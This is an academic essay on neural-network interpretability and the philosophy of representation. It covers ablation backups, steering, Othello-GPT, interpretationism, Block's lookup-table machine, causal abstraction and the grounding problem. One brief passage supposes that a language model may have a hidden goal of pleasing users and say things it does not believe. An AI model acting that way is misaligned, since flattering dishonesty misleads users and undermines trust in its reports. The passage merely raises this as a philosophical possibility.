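In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) discuss a real case in the language model GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, which are parts that move information between words, help produce this name. Before ablation, the score for the correct name is 2.57 higher than for the other name. Ablating all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating both groups does 1.9 times as much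 damage as expected from their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by ablating each of the other heads twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and picking out the heads whose ablation had a larger effect when the main heads were gone. This method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

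Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such parts are asleep until something fails. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true, and weakened the one or two neurons that matter most in each model by degrees. A backup that switches on would do nothing for a while and then start to help. Instead, for 68 of the 81 later components that they tested, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line,

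E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for each component. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, which means that the component works against the main neurons. When an ablation weakens the main neurons, this opposition weakens too, and the answer changes less than expected. Seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 small also behaved this way. A test at a single dose can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup, but in both cases it makes the ablated part look less important than it is.

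### Steering too hard

The straight lines hold only for doses between the component's two natural values, and the response levels off beyond them. Many steering experiments use doses far outside this range. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had found in unmodified models and applied them at up to four times normal strength in models with planted paths. On the gender task, for the more visible kinds of path, 39–63% of the successes in the two Pythia models relied mainly on the planted paths, even though these paths were absent when DAS found the directions.

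The direction of steering can also cause problems. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. If the activations for the seven days lie on a circle, a straight line between two of them passes through points inside the circle that don't correspond to any day. Steering along straight lines produced outputs unlike the model's natural ones, while steering along the curve changed the output smoothly and in order from one day to the next. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also cites work in which the effect of steering came partly from irrelevant biases and some concepts responded in the opposite direction.

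Some of these concerns apply to Othello-GPT. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits on networks that had learned several versions of the game, and it warns that editing every layer may be a stronger intervention than necessary. It also found that edits to a variant's board worked about as well with a probe for ordinary Othello as with the variant's own probe, although the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. Even when an edit succeeds, then, the edited direction may only approximate the vehicle.

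Still, the Othello results are hard to explain by the strength of the edit alone. A strong edit can make a language model output "rugby" regardless of what the rest of the network computes, but such an edit is much less likely to produce the correct list of legal moves on a thousand different boards, some of which can't occur in a real game. To produce those lists, the later layers must already have some way to work out legal moves from the part of the activation that was edited.

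## Meaning from behaviour

The edits to Othello-GPT leave open why the edited part of its activations should count as representing a board. One answer is interpretationism, according to which a system has a belief or a concept if attributing it gives the best overall account of what the system does. On this view, the system's internal workings matter only through their effects on behaviour.

### Interpreting from scratch

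In 1973 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out what a stranger believes, wants and means without knowing any of these beforehand, a task he called radical interpretation. A year later David Lewis replied by asking how to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of an imaginary stranger, Karl, from the physical facts about him. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter can use only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis's can also use facts about his brain.

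Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is closer to Davidson's approach. Someone who takes this stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

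This leaves room for more than one interpretation of the same behaviour. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner knows that there is dirt at exactly one end of the room, and it heads east. The value it expects from going east is

V(east) = p(dirt in the east) × u(cleaning the east end),

where p is a probability and u is how much the robot values the result. Perhaps it gives the east a probability of 0.8 and values both ends equally, at 1. Then the expected values are 0.8 for going east and 0.2 for going west. Or perhaps it considers both ends equally likely but values a clean east end at 1.6 and a clean west end at 0.4. The expected values are again 0.8 and 0.2, so both interpretations predict the same choice, even if one trip uses more battery.

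More behaviour can distinguish the two interpretations. If the robot can see equal amounts of dirt at both ends, the first interpretation predicts no preference and the second predicts it will go east. This is why interpretationists look for the best overall account, not just one that fits a single action. But Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave some indeterminacy.

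### Do language models have beliefs?

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models by considering names the models invent. A model can draw a picture with typed characters and invent a name for one part of it. Most words in its output could inherit their meaning from the human texts in its training data, but no human has used this name for this part. The name's meaning is easier to explain if the model intended it to refer to that part. According to interpretationism, the model has this intention if attributing it explains the model's behaviour well.

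According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone who says that a chatbot answered their question should accept that it has beliefs and intentions. But people also say that a search engine answered their question, so this everyday description may be too loose to support the conclusion.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is more cautious. It cites experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offer did not change. Agents that write software provide stronger evidence. They break a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails, so it is natural to say that such an agent believes a test is failing and wants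 to fix it.

The paper also gives three reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may leave competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first reason seems weak, since employees also get many of their goals from someone else. The second depends on how a company builds its product. The third is more serious because it fits a well-known weakness of language models, that a small change in wording can greatly change the answer. If no single set of beliefs and desires explains the answers, an interpretationist has little reason to attribute one.

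The paper suggests two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The first reply makes attributions less useful, because what an agent believes in one conversation may not predict what happens in the next. The second needs independent evidence, since a hidden wish to please could explain almost any answer.

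Some of the dispute is about the word "belief". In the abstract of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition for a new term, which leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. The new term may also soften DeVita's complaint, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures might have beliefs under interpretationism, and they do not think beliefs require consciousness or intelligence.

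### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers's programme of propositional interpretability aims to find out which propositions a system believes, wants or considers likely. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". A list of active concepts would not show this, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system believes a proposition or wants it to be true, because a system that believes lenders often turn down a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

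The long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of a system's attitudes as they change. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a probability of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A complete log may be impossible because a system arguably has infinitely many beliefs. If it believes that the bridge is large, for example, it arguably also believes that either the bridge is large or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements or the most important attitudes. Ideally, the log would also show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

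Chalmers lets the interpreter use the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, as well as relevant facts about its environment. He calls this computational interpretation, and it is closer to Lewis's version than to Davidson's. Behaviour still has a special role, because Chalmers thinks belief and desire plausibly consist partly in a system's tendency to do what it believes will get it what it wants. Internal facts can help decide between interpretations, but an interpretation that ignored this link to behaviour would hardly be about beliefs and desires.

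Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe for names, another for countries and a third to tell which name goes with which country. The third probe is needed to distinguish "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" from the same sentence with the countries swapped. The method produces propositions, but only of kinds that the researchers chose in advance.

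Behaviour matters even when researchers have found a mechanism. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But later tests found that a model edited this way did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". Someone reading the log entry "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would expect the travel advice but not this failure. The edit changed something the model uses, but an interpretationist could reasonably hesitate to call the result a belief.

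Some systems may be too simple for the terms "belief" and "desire" to suit them, so Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes that do not require a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

### The case for starting with behaviour

An interpretationist does not need to know whether neurons, dictionary items or some other directions are a network's real units. Lederman and Mahowald stress that a belief does not have to correspond to anything in particular inside the system, such as a single neuron. Two dictionaries for the same model may list different features without necessarily implying different beliefs.

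The view also explains how differently built systems can share a concept. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information very differently from ours, but it would be chauvinistic to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent. Similarly, the seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello could share the concept of a legal move even if no neuron in one had a counterpart in another.

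Interpretationism can also help explain error. The network's workings alone could not show that the robot had mistaken its position when it hit the wardrobe, but an interpreter can also consider the robot's goals. The robot steers around furniture everywhere else, so avoiding collisions seems to be one of its goals. The crash therefore makes more sense if the robot was wrong about where it was.

### Answers from a giant table

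Block's main example, published in 1981, is a machine whose behaviour seems to mislead us about its mind. It takes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in that time, and Block imagines a team of programmers listing all those in which one side always replies sensibly.

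When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". A programmer thought of every clever joke it makes and put it in the table.

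Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. The same argument applies to beliefs. If the machine replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a belief about France may best explain its answers, but the machine has only matched strings.

Li and colleagues give a much smaller example, a program that predicts the board in tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) by looking up the moves so far in a table. It predicts perfectly, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the game. Counting unfinished games, there are 549,945 possible sequences of one or more moves, which lead to only about 5,500 different boards. For example, if X plays the centre, O the top left and X the bottom right, the board is the same as if X had played those two squares in the opposite order. The table has separate entries for these two sequences and nothing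 that represents the board they share, so changing one entry would leave the other as it was.

### Replies to the lookup tables

One reply is that Block's machine could never exist. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. There would then be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 such sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Real language models cannot work like Block's machine because, as Millière and Buckner point out, they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that isn't in their training data.

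Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot object that Alan Turing never made such a claim. On their reading, Turing held only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the test think. That would make behaviour good evidence of belief in real networks, but it wouldn't show that behaviour is what makes an attribution of belief correct, which interpretationists need to show. The size objection also doesn't apply to the tic-tac-toe table, which would easily fit on a phone.

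Another proposal is to require that a system produce its answers without such an explosion in memory or search. David Dowe and Alan Hájek, for example, require programs to compress information about the world. Block replies that anyone who sets a condition on how a system produces its answers has given up the purely behavioural view. That seems right, although an interpretationist might be willing to give it up.

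Lookup tables also have trouble with new cases. Block's machine has no information about events after its programmers finished, and it has no replies once the hour is up. Block answers that someone stranded on an island for 25 years could be intelligent without knowing the news, and that no human could keep up a conversation for 500 years either. But the objection from new cases is stronger for judging real networks than he allows. Li and colleagues say the crucial question is often whether good performance will extend beyond the kind of data used in the test. Othello-GPT passed such a test on openings left out of its training data, for which a table of the training games would have had no entries. The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues used in their Othello experiments, is likewise a way to infer a world model from how a network extrapolates.

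The complete tic-tac-toe table covers every possible game, so there are no new cases to test within tic-tac-toe. A researcher could try a larger board, but a network built for nine squares might fail on it too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. For this argument to work, something in the conversation must reveal that lack, even though the programmers can include whatever a sensible person would say.

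In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) questions whether such a program would lack a mind. Suppose scientists had a computer model of a human mind. An automatic process could compute and store its replies to every possible conversation, so no programmer would have to think them up. McDermott regards the resulting table as an optimised version of the original program, and argues that if the original had mental states, the table should have them too.

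The tic-tac-toe table shows where this argument may go wrong. Someone could write a program that keeps track of the board, run it on every sequence of moves and store the results in a table. The table would give the same answers as the program, but it would lack the step in which different sequences lead to the same stored board. McDermott's argument works only if removing such steps makes no difference to a system's mental states, which Block denies.

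Block's conclusion is compatible with much of interpretationism. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up ready-made answers, and doesn't require intelligent systems to process information as humans do. So one could still attribute the same beliefs to humans and Martians on the basis of their behaviour, without attributing them to the lookup table.

### From a whole system to one activation

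Interpretationism affects how researchers can look for beliefs inside a network. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a probe may not distinguish believing something from accepting it for some purpose. For example, a builder might plan a budget around the highest price estimate without believing the work will cost that much. Belief tends to respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers need to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the system behaves.

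*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests that full access to a model's internals should make the question easier to answer for those who define belief by internal representations. Friedman and Duede reply that this access may be neither necessary nor sufficient. They recommend combining internal methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts.

Behavioural tests could also provide better labels for probes. A probe for truth usually learns from statements that researchers have labelled true or false. If the model is mistaken about a statement, the label doesn't match the model's belief. Researchers could instead label each statement by whether the model consistently acts as if it were true, then look for activations that match these labels.

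Even perfect behavioural labels would not determine which activation carries the content. In the earlier two-unit network, h₁ and h₂ always have the same value, so rewiring the output from 2h₁ to 2h₂ would not change the behaviour for any input. An interpreter who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which of the two units the network uses.

Some beliefs may have no activation of their own. If a system that believes the bridge is large also believes endless statements of the form "the bridge is large or …", it can't store each of them separately. Attributing these beliefs to the system may correctly describe what it is disposed to do, but searching the network for a separate representation of each one would be a mistake.

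## Meaning from causal role inside the network

If content depends on causal role, what a state stands for depends on what causes it, how it affects other states, and how it contributes to the output. Rewiring the two-unit network so that its output depends on h₂ instead of h₁ can therefore change what the units stand for, even though the network's behaviour stays the same. This view also explains what the tic-tac-toe table lacks, which is a state that plays the role of the board.

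The general theory, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, holds that the meaning of a representation is its role in perception, thought and decision-making (Block 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). This role includes what the representation would do if the inputs or other states were different. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept of a vixen means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Some effects of a thought are not part of its meaning, such as any benefit happy thoughts may have for the immune system.

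The theory suits terms that people can only learn together. Nobody can define "force", "mass" or "momentum" without using other terms from Newtonian mechanics. Students learn these terms together by using them to solve problems.

### Concepts learned from text

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the theory to networks trained only on text. They reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words but could not pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone cannot teach a system what words mean.

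Piantadosi and Hill answer that a word's meaning often doesn't come from the things it refers to. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, for intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Roughly, all these stamps are things that someone pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore learned part of the concept. The octopus still lacks parts of some concepts, such as what a coconut looks like, much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of today's concept of water.

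To tell what a model means, researchers therefore have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Its training data and training objective alone are not enough. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a model these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can similarly infer a theory of gravity from the moon's path because gravity shapes that path.

However, much of their evidence about internal relations is only indirect, because it consists of models' ability to tell stories, answer questions and solve problems. They also point out that distances between word vectors match human judgements of similarity. But simple counts of which words occur together produce some of the same geometry, and a distance between two vectors doesn't show that the model uses the relation between the two concepts.

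### From three tests to a causal model

Harding turns the test of use into a precise condition on edits. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read a property off an activation. She therefore lets a whole set of probes stand in for them, namely the accurate ones that are plausible models of what the later layers do. For example, they might have to be linear and no larger than necessary. An edit a removes information from the activation h if

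H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every probe g in this set. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the probe's guess is. If a probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.9 and "noun" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. An edit that changes both probabilities to 0.5 raises it to 1 bit. If such an edit leaves the rest of the activation alone and the network then does worse at its task, the network was using the information.

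Harding's test for misrepresentation relies on edits that change or correct the label used by later layers. If BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that label should make it accept the sentence about John dancing waltzes.

These tests start from a property that a researcher has chosen. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, also explains where a state's content could come from. It uses a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if both differ. One algorithm for this is

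B₁ = same(A₁, A₂), B₂ = same(A₃, A₄), C = same(B₁, B₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the shapes, A₃ and A₄ are the expressions on the faces, and "same" gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

If the inputs already stand for shapes and faces and the output for yes or no, B₂'s place in the algorithm makes it stand for "these faces have the same expression". B₂ also passes the three tests: it carries information about whether the faces match, C depends on it, and it can be wrong. For example, setting B₂ to 0 when both faces are smiling gives the wrong answer.

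A network implements the algorithm if corresponding edits to the two give matching results. The parts of the network that correspond to B₁ and B₂ then stand for the same things as B₁ and B₂. These parts need not be groups of neurons. In a network trained on this task, Geiger and other colleagues could not match B₁ and B₂ to sets of neurons, but found a good match after rotating the layer's activation space.

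### When the match is not perfect

The actual role of a concept includes mistakes in its use. People sometimes take coyotes for dogs, so the role that "dog" plays in their thinking includes being applied to some coyotes. Block also discusses Saul Kripke's puzzle about someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5. This person may have added wrongly, or may use "+" to mean a different function, which gives 5 here but matches addition everywhere else.

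The same choice came up when the robot hit the wardrobe, and the face-matching algorithm makes it more precise. Suppose a network can tell apart 100 facial expressions, which makes 10,000 ordered pairs, and follows the simple algorithm above for all but one of them. When it sees a smile followed by a smirk, it enters the state that normally goes with matching faces and gives the wrong answer. Under the simple algorithm, the network has misrepresented the faces as matching. A second algorithm, which replaces B₂ with a variable that is also 1 for a smile followed by a smirk, fits the network perfectly, and under it the network has misrepresented nothing. The simple algorithm is still the better description, because it is shorter and predicts just as well what the network will do with a 101st expression.

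The choice is harder if the network confuses every pair of expressions in which the mouths have a similar shape. "The mouths have a similar shape" is then also a short description, and it predicts the network's answers for new expressions better than "the expressions are the same" does. It also fits the network's workings better, and the network's answers count as errors only by an outside standard, such as the task it was trained for. So a nearly matching algorithm can explain some errors, but it works best when the exceptions have no pattern.

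### Robust behaviour in place of error

*Representation in large language models* offers four conditions that are together enough for a state to count as a representation. The state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to exploit this information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The paper does not require that the state could misrepresent.

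These conditions exclude much of the information a state carries by accident. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but a traveller who uses the map does nothing related to ink. The conditions also allow for representations that are used badly. A traveller who always lines up the map's compass the wrong way round will get lost, but still has a map. Harding's test could miss this case because it checks whether removing the information worsens performance, and this traveller might do better without the map.

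*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds Harding's third test redundant for its purposes. It focuses on representations of truth and adds requirements, such as coherence, that make sense only for beliefs.

The four conditions are better at testing a proposed content than at choosing between two. Suppose a state in the vacuum cleaner's network varies with both how far east the robot is and how bright the image is, because the only window is on the east side. The robot's steering is then related to both. Moving a lamp around the room could separate them, since the robot may still steer well when the brightness changes. If the two features never separate in any situation the robot can handle, the conditions seem to allow both contents.

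### What activates a unit and what it does

A unit's causal role includes both what activates it and how it affects the model's output, but researchers often label a unit by looking at only one of these. Both give the same label for a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes how the feature responded to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for the bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Because that value is far outside the feature's natural range, the experiment shows what the feature can make the model say more clearly than what it normally does.

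The two labels can also conflict. Piantadosi and Hill discuss the category "prime numbers or apples", which seems arbitrary until one learns of Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm and with whom one could discuss both. A unit could fire for primes and for apples, and have the sole effect of making the model more likely to mention Wilma. Such a unit would be polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but would have a single function if judged by what it does, like the neuron that pushed a model towards "John" for both a password cracker and an apostle. For this reason, Tigges and colleagues put function first and treat the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as secondary.

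Conversely, a unit could have one label by its inputs and arguably two by its effects. It might fire only for the word "bank" but make "river" more likely when the text is about water and "loan" more likely when it is about money.

In conceptual role semantics, a unit's meaning depends on both what activates it and what it affects, so the theory gives no rule for choosing a label when the two conflict. The choice affects what counts as an error, as it did for the V-shape neuron. A label based on the unit's inputs is more useful for predicting when it will fire, and one based on its outputs is more useful for predicting what will happen if someone switches it off.

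### If every relation counts

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that conceptual role semantics makes the meaning of any expression depend on its relations to every other expression. Two people who disagree about anything would then share no concepts. On this view, strictly speaking, none of a neural network's concepts would survive even a single training step, because the step slightly changes most of the weights and with them the relations between states.

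Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, accepts that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system. Piantadosi and Hill even see an advantage in connections between concepts. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because the concept of a stamp already depended on the concept of payment.

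Block offers less drastic replies. One is that only some relations determine meaning, such as those that explain the others. Someone who believes that rattling snakes are especially dangerous will infer danger from "this is a rattling snake", but this inference need not be part of what "rattling" or "snake" means. Another is that psychology may only need concepts that are similar enough, not identical.

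Causal abstraction makes the first reply precise. An algorithm specifies only a few relations, so two networks that implement the face-matching algorithm both represent "these faces have the same expression", even if no neuron in one resembles a neuron in the other. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares the study of networks to the study of the weather, where large-scale patterns also emerge from many small interacting variables.

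The answer still depends on how detailed an algorithm one chooses. A network that confuses a smile with a smirk shares B₂ with a perfect network under the simple algorithm, but not under the one that includes the exception. Sharing a concept is therefore a matter of degree, which seems less troubling than concluding that no two systems ever share one.

### If any mapping is allowed

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a different problem, about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Suppose a rock warms from 10.1 to 10.2, 10.3 and then 10.4 degrees, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we count 10.1 and 10.3 degrees as A, and 10.2 and 10.4 as B, the rock has gone through the program's states in order. Putnam argued that, by this standard, ordinary objects run every program of a certain simple kind. Searle suggested that the wall behind him would be running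 a word processor. If content depends on what a system computes, the same standard implies that rocks and walls represent almost anything.

Chalmers replied that a physical system implements a program only if it would also have behaved as the program specifies in situations that didn't occur. If the program would have moved to state C after a button press, the rock must have something that corresponds to the button, and triggering it must lead to a temperature that translates as C. Chalmers also required the program's state to have several parts, each with its own counterpart in the physical system, and required these counterparts to affect each other as the program specifies. An arbitrary translation of the rock's temperatures doesn't meet these requirements.

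Causal abstraction builds in such demands, since it checks what happens after edits. But it does not always pick out a single algorithm. Suppose a network's middle layer copies three inputs, so that h = (a, b, c), and the output adds them. Both of the earlier algorithms for adding three numbers fit this network. To edit S = a + b, we can change only the first number. For the inputs (1, 2, 3), setting S to 9 gives the activation (7, 2, 3) and the output 12, as the first algorithm predicts. To edit T = b + c, we can change only the second number. Setting T to 12 gives (1, 9, 3) and the output 13, as the second algorithm predicts. Both algorithms pass every such test, although the network adds all three numbers in one step.

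This example needs only linear translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger result for translations of unlimited complexity. The result covers tasks whose possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can, and networks that solve their task, never give two inputs the same activation, and can produce every output from some activation in each layer. For any algorithm that solves the task, there is a translation under which such a network implements it, provided the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

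The translation can do this because each activation identifies the input it came from. It can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and select an activation that the later layers will turn into the required answer. As with an overly powerful probe, the result may depend more on the researcher's tool than on the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations on real networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. In language models with random weights, which could not do the task, edits to this variable had the predicted effect 100% of the time.

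When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on some names and tested it on others, it failed. In a version of the "same or different" task, no translation they trained did better than about 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the items. Even if a suitable translation exists, researchers may not be able to find it.

### Limits on the mapping

One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the names task, linear translations worked better as the model learned the task, while the most complex ones worked almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that the linear translations reflected something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Some small networks also store information that linear translations miss, for instance by using a vector's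 direction to represent a symbol and its size to represent the symbol's position in a sequence. In the example of adding three numbers, allowing only linear translations doesn't rule out either algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that networks implement many algorithms, but argues that not all of them explain what the networks do. It describes a circuit for the face-matching task with two middle units. The first computes whether the shapes match, but no other unit uses its value. The second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. This circuit also implements the original algorithm if researchers are allowed to rewire units as well as overwrite their values. One can even tell whether the faces match by checking whether the two units have the same value. Still, it would be odd to explain the circuit's success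 by saying that it first compares the faces.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation should help predict what happens in new cases. If a child has learned to compare two relations, the child should also be able to do so when arrows replace the faces, as long as they can tell up from down. In a network, the part that corresponds to B₂ should then take the right value for arrows too. The paper cites evidence that linear translations can help predict how language models handle such variations, for example when a price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. By this standard, the translation that failed on new names explains little about how the model works.

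This is the most convincing reply, because it gives researchers something to test. It also weakens the claim that causal role alone determines content. How far an explanation should generalise depends partly on what someone wants to explain. Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves conclude that explaining behaviour in new situations requires knowing how a system learns.

### Structure without a subject

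Even if only one mapping were left, it might not determine what the network's states are about. In a thought experiment by Putnam, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its lakes contain a different chemical that looks and behaves like water. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth have states with the same internal roles, yet arguably only the person on Earth is thinking about water. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives a version in which two identical teenagers both think "Michael Jackson struts" but are thinking about different people, so one thought can be true while the other is false.

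The same question arises for Othello-GPT. The structure of its internal board would equally fit a game in which players switch coloured lamps on a wall by the same rules, so nothing inside the network makes its states stand for discs rather than lamps.

*Representation in large language models* describes an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that shows how a model can use the relations between colours even when the colours have the wrong names. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colour space, so that the codes went with different names but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random.

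Piantadosi and Hill cite this work as evidence that language models have already learned how colours relate to each other. The result supports that, but the relations fitted the false pairings as well as the true ones, so the model needed the examples to determine which code went with which name.

One reply, Block's two-factor view, splits meaning in two. The internal role explains what the two teenagers have in common, and a separate link to the world determines whom each is thinking about. Fodor and Lepore ask what holds the two factors together, and why a thought couldn't have the role of "water is greenish" but be true exactly when 3 is a prime number. Block answers that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they count both as parts of meaning.

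Harman instead holds that functional role involves "relations to things in the world", as quoted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. Block calls such roles "long-arm", as opposed to "short-arm" roles that stop at the senses and muscles. The vacuum cleaner's long-arm role includes the living room, so the same network in a robot next door would represent a different room.

How much this matters depends on what is being represented. Harding points out that internal roles may be enough for properties of the input itself, such as whether a word is a noun. For properties of the world beyond the text, she thinks the theory needs either Block's second factor or Harman's longer roles. The face-matching example has the same gap, because B₂ stands for matching expressions only if the inputs already stand for faces.

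## Meaning from training history and links to the world

The examples of Twin Earth and the two teenagers suggest that a state's internal role doesn't settle what the state is about. Something must also connect the state to one thing in the world rather than another. For a person thinking about water, the obvious candidate is a history of seeing, drinking and talking about the liquid in the local lakes. A network trained only on text has no such history, so many philosophers doubt that its states are about anything except text.

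### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument for this doubt is Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and the octopus listens in. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders. Its replies look sensible, but the word "coconut" in them seems to mean something only because the islanders read it that way.

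Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore change the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. The argument is then only about whether the octopus's signals have a meaning of their own, and no longer includes a prediction about behaviour.

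In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry leads only to more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version of this problem for neural networks the vector grounding problem. A language model turns text into vectors, those vectors into other vectors, and the last ones into text, without any contact with the things the text describes. It seems to lack "referential grounding", their term for whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about.

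### From selection to content

According to teleosemantics, developed by Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea among others, this connection lies in the past. The account starts from a theory of biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped, so the heart's function is to pump. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently.

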